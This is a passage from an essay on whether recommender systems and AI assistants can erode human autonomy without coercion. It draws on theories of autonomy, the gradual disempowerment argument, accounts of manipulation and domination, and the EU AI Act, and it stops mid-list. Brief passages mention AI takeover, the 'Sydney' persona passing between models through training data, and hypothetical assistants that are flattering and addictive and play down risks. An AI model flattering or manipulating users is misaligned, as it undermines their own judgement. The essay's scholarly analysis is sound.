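# Whether AI can erode human autonomy without coercion

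## Autonomy, coercion and manipulation

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by acting on one's own values and reasons, with real options to choose from. Philosophers have mostly discussed its loss in connection with force, threats, brainwashing and deceit. Software now influences everyday life in a different way. It ranks the films, news and products that people see, and in some workplaces it assigns the shifts. AI assistants, which are conversational systems built on language models, answer questions and draft letters, and AI agents book and buy things for people. These systems often have more information about a situation than the person in it, and they rarely use threats. Whether they can still reduce people's control over their lives is disputed, in good part because people disagree about what autonomy is.

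Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that official guidelines on AI use "autonomy" to mean quite different things. An expert group advising the European Commission wanted to protect people from unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, while the OECD wanted to protect a "capacity for human determination". Prunkl traces the difference to two parts of autonomy. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are not the product of distorting outside influence. Agency means that she can act on them and has meaningful options for doing so. A rule against fraudulent online advertising protects authenticity, but it does not protect the agency of a passenger who cannot make a driverless car stop.

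Some older distinctions help keep the worry in proportion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman separates freedom, which is the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are one's own. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot stop smoking. And basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult, differs from an ideal of full self-government that few people, if any, ever reach. Nobody loses basic autonomy by following a film recommendation, but a person could gradually lose control over some part of her life.

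### Endorsement, history and options

Endorsement theories start from the fact that people can do what they want and still wish they did not want it. Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College explain its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be her will. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients but has no wish to take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants that desire not to be his will. When he gives in, the force that moves him is in a sense not his own. A "wanton" addict has no preference about which of his desires moves him to act.

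Frankfurt was writing about free will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, writers on autonomy adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s. He first required that autonomous people identify with their desires, but later required only that they be able to ask whether they do.

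The endorsement theory is awkward to apply to the willing addict, who could not get rid of his craving if he tried but is delighted to have it. Frankfurt held that this man takes the drug freely even though his will is not free. Someone who cannot put down a video feed, and is glad of it, is in much the same position, and it is hard to say on an endorsement theory what she has lost.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes two other objections to Frankfurt's account. The first is that if a desire needs approval from a higher one, the higher one seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. The second objection, which is more serious for the present subject, is that a hypnotist could plant the second-order volition along with the desire,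 and the victim would still pass Frankfurt's test.

Christman answered by looking at how the desire came about. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, reproduces his first condition: a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Christman also required that the reflection itself be free of distorting factors, which deals with the hypnotist. But a person may love being able to play the piano and hate the way she was taught, and it is unclear which attitude should count. The "would not have resisted" test is also unreliable, since what someone would have done in an imagined situation can depend on accidental details of that situation.

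Christman later asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on it critically. Prunkl concludes from this version that researchers cannot tell from users' clicks whether a system manipulates them. Researchers have to give users a chance to reflect, and then ask whether they stand by their choices.

A person's desires can pass all of these tests even when she has nothing to choose between. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy as suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz's best-known example is a man who has fallen into a pit. No one pushed or tricked him, and his mind works as well as ever, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes a person with few or no significant options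 who happens to get the life she would have picked. She is satisfied, but Wall thinks she still lacks something, because she has no control over whether she gets that life.

A person may be satisfied because she has adjusted her preferences to the options she has. Prunkl names software that preselects content as a possible cause of such adaptive preferences.

More options are not always better for autonomy. Wall points out that people tend to take up enticing options once they are available, including some that lead them away from plans they made with a clear head, so adding such an option can set back their autonomy. Whether bad options matter to autonomy is disputed. Raz held that they make no difference to its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that this is too strong, and Wall thinks that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate range.

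### An evening's film, six ways

Ines has a free evening and means to watch a documentary about glaciers. Her flatmate Tom would rather she watched a thriller.

Suppose first that Tom threatens to move out the next day and leave her with the whole rent if she watches the documentary. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that makes the alternatives unacceptable. She could still watch the documentary, but the threat makes that option unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes one threshold for coercion from Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who require incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

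Tom could instead falsely tell her that the documentary left the service last week. This would be plain deception. She would still have the same options, but she could not use one that she believed was gone.

In a third version Tom says nothing false. He knows that Ines cannot leave a story unfinished, so he waits until she is tired and puts on the first ten minutes of the thriller while the kettle boils. This is manipulation, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Raz distinguished it from coercion by saying that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is essentially bypassed reasoning, trickery or pressure. Many accounts require it to stay hidden, which suits Tom's trick but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because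 they are hard to miss.

Tom could also argue for the thriller by telling Ines that it leaves the service at midnight, that it is by a director she likes, and that the documentary will be there all month. If these claims are true, and she can weigh them and say no, he is using rational persuasion.

In a version of the example without Tom, the streaming service starts the thriller ten seconds after the previous programme ends, unless Ines picks something else. This default is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any options or much changing their price or the effort they take. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for deliberate influences of this sort that aim at better choices. A company that uses the technique to increase viewing time may not have that aim.

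Some influence on people's choices is inevitable, but that does not excuse every deliberate use of it. Defenders of nudges often point out that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will bump into each other whatever they do, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors has still done something wrong.

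Finally, Ines may say "you choose." This is delegation, handing a decision to another person or system, and it need not be a loss of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count consent to guidance by others among the things a person can do autonomously.

The difficulty arises when people hand over many choices, and Wall's distinction between two conceptions of an autonomous life helps explain it. On the first, a life is autonomous if the person chose it autonomously, even if she chose to obey someone else from then on. On the second, she has to keep making her own decisions. Wall adopts the second conception but allows for binding commitments such as an equal marriage, which closes off some options but leaves enough open. Someone who lets another choose one film for her loses no autonomy on either view. Someone who permanently hands over the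 choice of how to spend every evening may still be autonomous on the first view but not on the second.

| What happens to Ines | Does it remove options? | Does it stay hidden? | Does anyone intend it? | Could she reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (coercion) | In effect, yes | No | Yes | Not while the threat stands |
| Lie (deception) | No, but she thinks one has gone | Yes | Yes | Yes, once she finds out |
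| Known weakness (manipulation) | No | Usually | Yes, with Tom; unclear with software | Yes, with some effort |
| Argument (rational persuasion) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preset (nudge) | No | The preset is visible, the reason for it may not be | Usually | Yes, with one press |
| Handing over (delegation) | No | No | Ines does | Yes, while she can still judge for herself |

Software is hard to classify mainly because of the column on intention. Tom has a plan for Ines's evening, while a ranking program has a target, and perhaps no engineer ever thought about her weakness for unfinished stories. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) describes two views. On the traditional view, computers have no intentions of their own and inherit those of the people who make and own them. On a more technical view, the program is itself a goal-directed agent, which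 reaches its target whenever the user behaves as its priorities require. Anyone who thinks manipulation needs a manipulator has to decide between these views before applying the third row to software.

The last column also looks different over a longer period. Ines can easily take back tonight's choice from Tom. But Prunkl lists loss of competence among the risks of routinely outsourcing decisions, and a person who has lost that competence still has the formal power to take decisions back but may no longer be able to use it well.

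### How the software comes to know Ines

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user by predicting how she will respond. It starts with records, some of which she provides explicitly, such as ratings. Most are by-products of use, such as what she played, how long she stayed and what she shared.

The next step is comparison, and Bonicalzi and colleagues describe the main methods. Collaborative filtering compares Ines with other users. Suppose that 200 other subscribers finished the same three heist films as she did, and that 120 of them went on to finish the thriller and 30 the documentary. A crude system would estimate her chances of finishing the two films at 60% and 15%, and put the thriller at the top of the screen. The calculation doesn't use any information about what either film is about. This method works badly for new subscribers, who have no viewing history,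 which engineers call the cold start problem. Content-based methods match features of the item, such as length, cast and year, to what she has chosen before. Large services such as Netflix and Amazon combine the two methods. Some systems also have users state their preferences directly, such as a maximum price on a rental site.

Systems that choose what to show people often score each option on more than a prediction of what the person will do. An advertising system, for example, may multiply the chance of a purchase by the income it would bring. If one advertisement has a 2% chance of earning the company £10 and another has a 5% chance of earning £2, their expected incomes are 20p and 10p. The system therefore shows the first advertisement, although the user is less likely to want that product.

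The system then adds her response to its records. If she plays the thriller because it was at the top, the play counts as evidence that she likes thrillers. She never scrolled to a documentary five rows down, so it had no chance of being played.

Bonicalzi and colleagues note that such systems tend to maximise predictive accuracy and neglect general satisfaction, novelty and the availability of alternatives. They may also fail to distinguish a real interest from a habit the user later regrets, such as watching one more video. In Frankfurt's terms, a viewing log records which desires Ines acted on, but not which ones she wanted to act on, unless somebody asked her.

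An AI assistant gets its information differently. Its language model produces text in response to text, and by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. During a conversation, the surrounding software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. A memory feature stores notes or past conversations and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input, so a remark Ines made in March can shape an answer in October.

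Ines connects her mail and calendar accounts once, which gives the model permission to search them. After that, when a question seems to call for it, the model produces a search request, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is given.

When Ines asks what to watch, the model's input may include a meeting at seven the next morning, a friend's email praising the thriller, and a stored note that she gave up on her last two documentaries. It suggests the thriller. All of these facts are true and she agreed to the access, but she may not know which of them led to the suggestion. This context has one clear advantage for her autonomy over a viewing log: she can tell the assistant that she would like to become someone who finishes documentaries, and it can remember that too. The context also covers far more of her life than films, and an AI agent with the same access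 can send replies and make bookings as well as suggest them.

### The disputed case

Suppose this goes on for two years. The service gets better at guessing, the assistant's suggestions fit Ines's evenings well, and she follows them more and more. She stops looking past the first row, and later stops browsing altogether. She also comes to follow suggestions about which news to read, how to reply to friends and which jobs to apply for, and she has no complaint about any of this.

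None of the six rows in the table quite describes her. She never said "you choose" about her life as a whole, only about many small things, and sometimes she didn't say it at all. An endorsement theorist would ask whether she approves of the desires she now acts on, and she probably does. A historical theorist would ask whether she would have resisted those desires had she watched them form, which nobody has tested. On an options theory, having the full catalogue counts towards her autonomy, but she has also come to resemble Wall's contented person, whose life suits her but is not under her control. Bonicalzi and colleagues leave open whether recommendations are a soft form of power that can defeat autonomy or the online equivalent of word of mouth.

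The dispute is therefore about cases in which a person decides less and less of her own life, even though nobody threatens her or tells her anything false, and perhaps nobody intends the result.

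## The case that people can be managed without force or deceit

On the erosion view, Ines has lost something and has not noticed, partly because she is content. *Behind the Paper*, a blog post about an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes the puzzle: "Nothing was forced. No options were removed. And still, outcomes felt guided." The post calls this the autonomy paradox. People feel in control when they are offered choices that suit them, but the way those choices are selected also steers them. The idea came from reading and everyday observation, not from an experiment.

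Researchers who build assistive robots have a similar worry. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define the erosion of autonomy as a gradual reduction in a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently. They think it can happen without coercion, when a robot helps too much or acts before anyone asks. One of their examples is a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. The refusal shows attachment to the seal, but it is weak evidence that the resident had lost the ability to make decisions.

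### The argument in six steps

No one author gives the full argument. Put together from several of them, it goes like this:

1. The system has more information that bears on a decision than the person does.
2. Its suggestions therefore turn out better, on average, than the choices she would make alone.
3. So each time she defers to it, deferring is the reasonable thing to do.
4. As she defers, she stops seeing the options it leaves out, and she loses the skill she would need to check it.
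5. The choices she makes under its guidance become training data for the next version.
6. People and companies that do without such systems fall behind those that use them, so abstaining gets more expensive.

If all this is right, Ines can end up with little control over her own life even though nobody forced or deceived her and she never took advice she had good reason to reject.

The first four steps draw most on *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025), by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp. Krook expects AI to become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. He predicts that people will then hand over more and more decisions, until it seems illogical to decide for oneself and get a worse result. Step 1 is a reconstruction that assumes less than Krook does. Ines's assistant can use the access she gave it to draw on more relevant facts than she has in mind, even if it is no cleverer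 than she is.

Krook supports step 2 with the example of driving. He cites an analysis of insurance data that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. But nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a bad result in driving. With jobs, friendships or a free evening, what counts as a better result depends on the person, and the system's own scores may not measure it. Andriella and colleagues point out that anticipating a user's needs and sparing her effort tend to raise scores for engagement and efficiency, even when they erode her autonomy. A system's scores could therefore rise every year without step 2 becoming true.

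An example with invented numbers shows how step 3 can leave someone worse off even when each decision is reasonable. Suppose Ines makes good choices, by her own standards, 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the assistant, so she defers to it. After two years without practice, she would choose well alone only 50% of the time. Then a new version of the assistant, built for a broader public, makes suggestions that suit her 65% of the time. Deferring is still her best option, but she is now worse off than when she started. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment in much the same way, as what the person could have achieved alone at the start minus what she can expect with the adviser, both valued by her original goals. On that measure, Ines was 10 points better off when she began deferring and is 5 points worse off at the end.

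The first half of step 4 comes from *Behind the Paper*, which emphasises that ranking systems affect which alternatives people notice. For the second half, Krook cites a survey in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But people may trust a tool more on easier tasks, and the survey relied on participants' own accounts of how hard they had thought. Krook also cites a study of the decline of skilled craft jobs in manufacturing, with data from more than 160 countries. Neither study measured whether people get worse at running their own lives.

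*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that AI-generated material becomes training data for later AI systems, and that companies which keep people in charge of decisions lose out to companies that don't. Steps 5 and 6 adapt these claims, and applying them to one person's choices is a reconstruction. Step 5 also leaves open whether the loop changes what the person wants, which is a question for formal models of preference shift. Abstaining from AI can put a person at a disadvantage. For example, someone who writes every job application herself may send five in the time other applicants send fifty.

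### A guardian for everyone

In the example, Ines loses out because the assistant gets worse, but Krook thinks she would lose out even if it didn't. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests, and compares life under it to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over the money and life choices of someone who supposedly cannot manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, even though she was still touring the world, and told the judge, "I just want my life back."

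The comparison with Spears involves force, because a judge took her decisions away and she asked for them back, whereas Ines can close the app. Krook's comparison with slaves whose owners called them happy also involves force. Krook also imagines a driverless car that refuses to take its passenger to a party in bad weather, which removes an option instead of just advising against it.

Krook's remaining assumption, that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy, is hard to reconcile with his claim that refusing good guidance would be illogical. If nothing can compensate for the loss, refusing is logical. Krook could answer that a single decision takes away very little autonomy and that only the total loss matters. But then he needs to explain why someone who sees that loss growing would not stop following the guidance. For that he has to rely on lost skills and on his assumption that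 institutions will come to prefer machine decisions.

### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher had described a similar predicament in government almost a decade earlier, in *The threat of algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm, and asked whether public decisions remain legitimate when officials rely heavily on algorithms to make them, setting aside the usual concerns about privacy and data protection.

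He modelled his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, which is rule by those who know most. Estlund argued that even if some people reliably know better than the rest what a country should do, that doesn't justify letting them rule, because citizens can reasonably refuse to accept their claim to know best. Algorithms raise the same problem, and their workings can be even harder to follow than an expert's reasoning.

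Suppose a council uses a program to rank families for social housing. The program's rankings prove better than the ones officials used to make. A councillor may overrule it, but she can't say where it has gone wrong. When she does overrule it, the results are usually worse, so after a while she stops. She still has all her legal powers, but the families no longer have anyone who can explain the decisions to them.

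Danaher considered two remedies. One was resistance, or keeping algorithms out of such decisions. The other was accommodation, or keeping them while finding ways for people to go on taking part, perhaps even by enhancing human abilities. He doubted that either would work without endangering other things people value about making decisions together.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a decision illegitimate only if it leads to a further wrong, such as a violation of citizens' rights. On this view, the council would be at fault if it owed a rejected family an explanation and couldn't give one, but not merely because nobody understood the ranking. Danaher later took a more mixed view, arguing in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020) that algorithmic governance can free people as well as enslave them.

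### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments and companies serve ordinary people as well as they do. They borrow the word "alignment" from AI research, where it refers to whether an AI system does what people want, and apply it to institutions. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions have always needed people to do their work and thinking. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to manage without it.

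Suppose a bus company's managers want to run a route on an icy mountain road. If enough drivers refuse, the route doesn't open. The drivers' ability to refuse gives passengers some protection, which they never voted for and may never hear about. If the buses drive themselves, the managers no longer need drivers, and passengers lose that protection.

Governments have needed people too, as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil. Rulers who don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them.

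In the economy, the weakening starts as AI systems take over jobs. People lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, and then some of the income that gave them influence as customers. Managers who would like to keep people in charge have to compete with companies that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. AI also strengthens existing bad incentives. If a company earns money by keeping people on an app longer than they would like, AI will help it do that more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, since money buys political influence and culture affects how people vote and shop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that individual users might contribute too, because important work could gradually drift away from what people care about if those who let an AI distort their values still produce more than those working without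 one.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, but their share of influence over events keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need to live.

### Culture without human hosts

The account of culture is the most relevant to Ines because it concerns how people come to have their desires. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves, in which some cultural variants spread and others die out. A cultural variant is a belief, custom, story or other item that people can pick up and pass on.

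Until recently, every cultural variant needed people to learn it, act on it and teach it to others, which limited how harmful it could be. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding converts or disappear, and a farming custom that ruins the farmers who follow it disappears when their farms fail. The limit was never strict, since many cruel customs have lasted for centuries. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that develops this argument, calls the limit a "weak but real guardrail".

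Older technologies such as the printing press changed how variants spread, but people still had to create and read them. AI systems can now produce songs, articles and images, and recommender systems select which of them reach an audience. AI systems can also be the audience, for instance when an assistant reads the news so its user doesn't have to. Once many readers are programs, writers have a reason to write for programs. A variant could then spread because AI systems copy it readily, even if it does people no good.

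Sahoo adds that AI systems can replace the people who help someone work out her values. If Ines goes to her assistant, and no longer to Tom, to talk over a quarrel, her view of what friends owe each other develops without much contact with friends.

Speed is a separate danger. Societies often learn to cope with a harmful pattern after living with it, as many people have learned to distrust emails from supposed princes asking for money. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to developing antibodies. AI systems can generate and test variants of a harmful pattern much faster than people can warn each other about them, so the next one may arrive before anyone has learned to deal with the last.

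Sahoo's example of the training loop in step 5 is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their text became available as training data for later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, not people, spread this pattern. But people provoked the behaviour, wrote the articles and decided what went into the training data. The case is good evidence that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through published text, but not that anyone's values changed.

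Kulveit and colleagues also apply their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to culture. In the relative form, people still have a culture and may well enjoy it, but AI systems make and select most of it, and people need AI help to follow some of it. In the absolute form, culture develops in ways that damage people's basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the relative form is not obviously bad, which is important because it is the form that Ines's life resembles.

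Sahoo is less willing to concede the point. People notice when they lose a job or their votes stop counting, but they judge culture by standards they get from it. Someone whose tastes have drifted will judge the drift by her new tastes and find nothing wrong. This is a fair explanation of how a loss could go unnoticed. It also makes the theory hard to test, because people could be satisfied even after losing control, so their satisfaction can't count against the theory.

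Sahoo's remedy is an index that doesn't depend on complaints. It is a weighted average of four quantities: the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, the share of selection decisions that people made, the amount and depth of people's contact with each other compared with their contact with AI, and the diversity of what AI systems produce and select. The index would detect a change in who makes and chooses culture, but it would not show whether people live by their own values, because a country where human censors approved every song could score well on the first two measures.

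### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to measure human influence, but they report no measured loss of it. They describe how such a loss could happen, and critics have asked whether something would stop it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would keep control through ownership. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. They would then decide what to buy, including which films and ideas, even if AI systems produced them all. On this view, the disempowerment scenario is convincing only if AI systems pursue something other than what people want, or if a few people end up with most of the power. The second case would still leave most people with very little influence.

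But ownership may not be enough. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King does not set the rates or decide how to spend the money. (English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, so this example doesn't show that owners can lose control quietly.) And if culture forms people's preferences, as Sahoo argues, then demand is not an independent check on supply. A partial answer in the notes is that people who fall for exploitative products will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. That could work against an app that leaves people sleepless and broke, but it would help less if people lost control while staying comfortable.

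According to the notes, handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that really served their interests might give them more effective control over what happens. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* argues that in daily life, a system that filters options can make people feel less overwhelmed, and one that takes over some decisions leaves them more attention for the rest.

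Even so, the notes then describe a version of the scenario that their author found more convincing than expected. In it, companies sell assistants that are subtly addictive and flattering, people come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. But this version relies on manipulation and misleading reassurance, so it doesn't show that people can lose control without them.

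Another objection is that a slow process leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people both lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. A takeover by AI systems is one way people could lose the means of recovery. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors said that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, but agreed that the paper had not spelled out the connection.

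The most detailed criticism is sociological. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario together with a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that the public in both is far too passive. All the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. He makes the same complaint about Krook, who describes future AI systems that run society without anyone challenging them.

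Jedlička has some historical support. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. He also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people are motivated to restore a freedom they value when they see it threatened. He doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because governments differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. Warnings like those of Kulveit and colleagues may turn out to be wrong if enough people act on them.

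Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had short-lived effects, and that a society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI systems and defend them. The people in his historical examples could see what they had lost; a weaver knew he had lost his work to a loom. Reactance requires a person to perceive a threat to her freedom, and Ines perceives none.

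His criticism is therefore stronger against a forecast of smooth, worldwide decline than against the argument about one person. Most of that argument could hold even in a society full of protest. The exception is step 6, because Ines will be under less pressure to defer if unions, regulators or customers make it easier to do without these systems.

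## The case that the real wrong is manipulation or unchecked power

On the erosion view, Ines could lose control of her life without anyone wronging her. Other writers who worry about the same systems think that somebody does commit a wrong, and that older concepts already describe it. Some say the wrong is manipulation, and others say it is unchecked power, which can be wrong even when the people who hold it behave well.

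### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Suppose a gambling site learns that a customer bets recklessly after midnight and sends its offers then. This is manipulation under the definition if she doesn't know why the offers come at that hour. A billboard with the same offer doesn't qualify, because its influence is open and it isn't aimed at any particular person's weakness.

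Companies have at least explored such targeting. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook had prepared for an advertiser, about detecting when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state.

Victims may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. In a companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), they argue that manipulation subverts a person's power to decide. Someone who gives in to a threat has weighed it and knows why she acted, while a manipulated person thinks the decision was all her own.

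*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that manipulation and loss of autonomy are different. Someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. When Tom tricked Ines with the thriller, he manipulated her for an evening, but she still runs her own life. Even a complete list of an app's manipulative features would not show how much control its users had lost.

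### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since people sometimes manipulate others openly. Klenk instead distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by the manipulator's carelessness about reasons. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reason to do so.

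Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the older word suggested laziness, and a manipulator can plan thoroughly. One of Klenk's examples is sharing fake news. People often choose what to share to show which group they belong to, without considering whether the story gives anyone a reason to believe something.

This account suits recommender systems well. Suppose a streaming service tests two images for the same film. A still that shows what the film is about gets 4% of viewers to press play. A still of a frightened face that appears in the film for two seconds gets 6%, so the service uses the face. The service may announce that it tests images, in which case little is hidden. On Klenk's account it is still manipulating viewers, because it would have picked the winner whether or not the image informed anyone. Oddly, the same would be true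 if the informative still had won.

A ranking program can't care about reasons, but Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that the people who design and use AI systems have duties about how those systems work. On that view, the company that chose the number of plays as the program's target is the one indifferent to reasons.

The drawback of Klenk's account is its breadth. A shopkeeper who plays slow music to keep customers browsing probably doesn't care whether the music gives them a reason to buy. Klenk could accept that this is harmless manipulation, but then calling something manipulation no longer shows that it is seriously wrong.

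### The hypernudge

In *'Hypernudge': Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung described a technique that makes both worries more pressing. An ordinary nudge, such as fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, is fixed and the same for everyone, and any customer can see it and complain. Software keeps adjusting a hypernudge to one person, as if each customer had a private shelf that changed between visits.

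Yeung described three flows of data behind personalized displays. A person's reactions change what she sees next. The same data goes to the company, which may use it for other purposes. Trends across all users also change what each of them sees. Because customers can't see each other's displays, they can't easily compare what they are shown.

Yeung doubted that privacy notices and consent could make constantly adjusted nudges legitimate, since few people can read every notice or foresee how companies will combine their data. Her argument is conceptual and does not establish how much more these nudges change behaviour than fixed ones.

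### Power in kind hands

The argument that the real wrong is unchecked power draws most on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). His standard example is a slave with a kind master. She may do as she likes, but only because he lets her, and she has good reason to keep him happy. Pettit considers her unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked and she could not stop him.

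He doesn't object to every kind of interference. In a later example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms.

A streaming company is in some ways like the kind master. It may rank films well for Ines this year and start ranking them for its own profit next year, without asking or telling her. How much this amounts to domination depends on how easily she can leave. A grocer who can rearrange his shelves doesn't dominate his customers if there is another shop across the road. An assistant with two years of notes about Ines and access to her mail is much harder to replace.

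Shoshana Zuboff applied related ideas to platforms in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies collect more data than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict behaviour, and sell the predictions. Influencing what people do makes the predictions more reliable, so companies have a reason to do it. One of her examples is the game *Pokémon Go*, whose maker took payments from businesses to place attractions at their premises so that players would walk there. She uses the term "instrumentarian power" for this ability to shape behaviour for other people's ends without violence or threats.

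Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes companies' boasts about their powers of persuasion too seriously, and that much of their power comes from monopoly. This is a good objection to claims about mind control but a much weaker one to Pettit's argument, because a monopolist with no special talent for persuasion can still change the terms for customers who have no alternative.

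Platforms stand between people and affect who can reach whom and what others notice. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that this amounts to governing. He allows that such power can be legitimate, since somebody has to set rules for shared spaces, but he argues that good aims are not enough to justify it. The people who hold the power must also have the right to it and follow proper procedures when they use it.

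### A well-meaning assistant

Suppose the company behind Ines's assistant has no hidden aim. It charges her a flat subscription fee and wants to give only suggestions that she would endorse on reflection. The assistant explains each suggestion and will list the notes it relied on.

Susser and colleagues' definition does not apply, because the influence is not covert and does not exploit a weakness. On Klenk's account, the company is not manipulating users if it added the explanations to help them judge the suggestions. By the same account, if it added them only because tests showed that users who read them accept more suggestions, the assistant is manipulative, even though the explanations are true and the advice is good. Yeung's worry about consent is weaker here because Ines can find out what shapes her suggestions, though she still can't see what other people get.

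Pettit would still find a wrong if the user couldn't easily leave, because the company could change the assistant at any time and she could do nothing about it. Lazar would still ask who gave the company its role and how anyone could hold it to account.

On Pettit's view, giving Ines more control over the assistant would reduce the company's domination of her, while kinder treatment by the company would not. Suppose she runs the same assistant on her own computer, and nobody else can alter it. The company no longer dominates her, and nobody manipulates her, because the assistant's explanations are true and meant to help her judge. She could still follow its suggestions for two years, stop looking for alternatives and become worse at choosing for herself. If she has lost some autonomy, neither manipulation nor domination explains the loss.

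A defender of the older concepts of manipulation and unchecked power can reply that the person in this case has only let a skill lapse, as most people have with long division, and that nobody has wronged her. That may well be right. But the erosion view doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so the reply settles the question only for those who already think a loss of autonomy must be somebody's fault.

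### Where European law draws the line

European Union law on these systems relies mainly on ideas about manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

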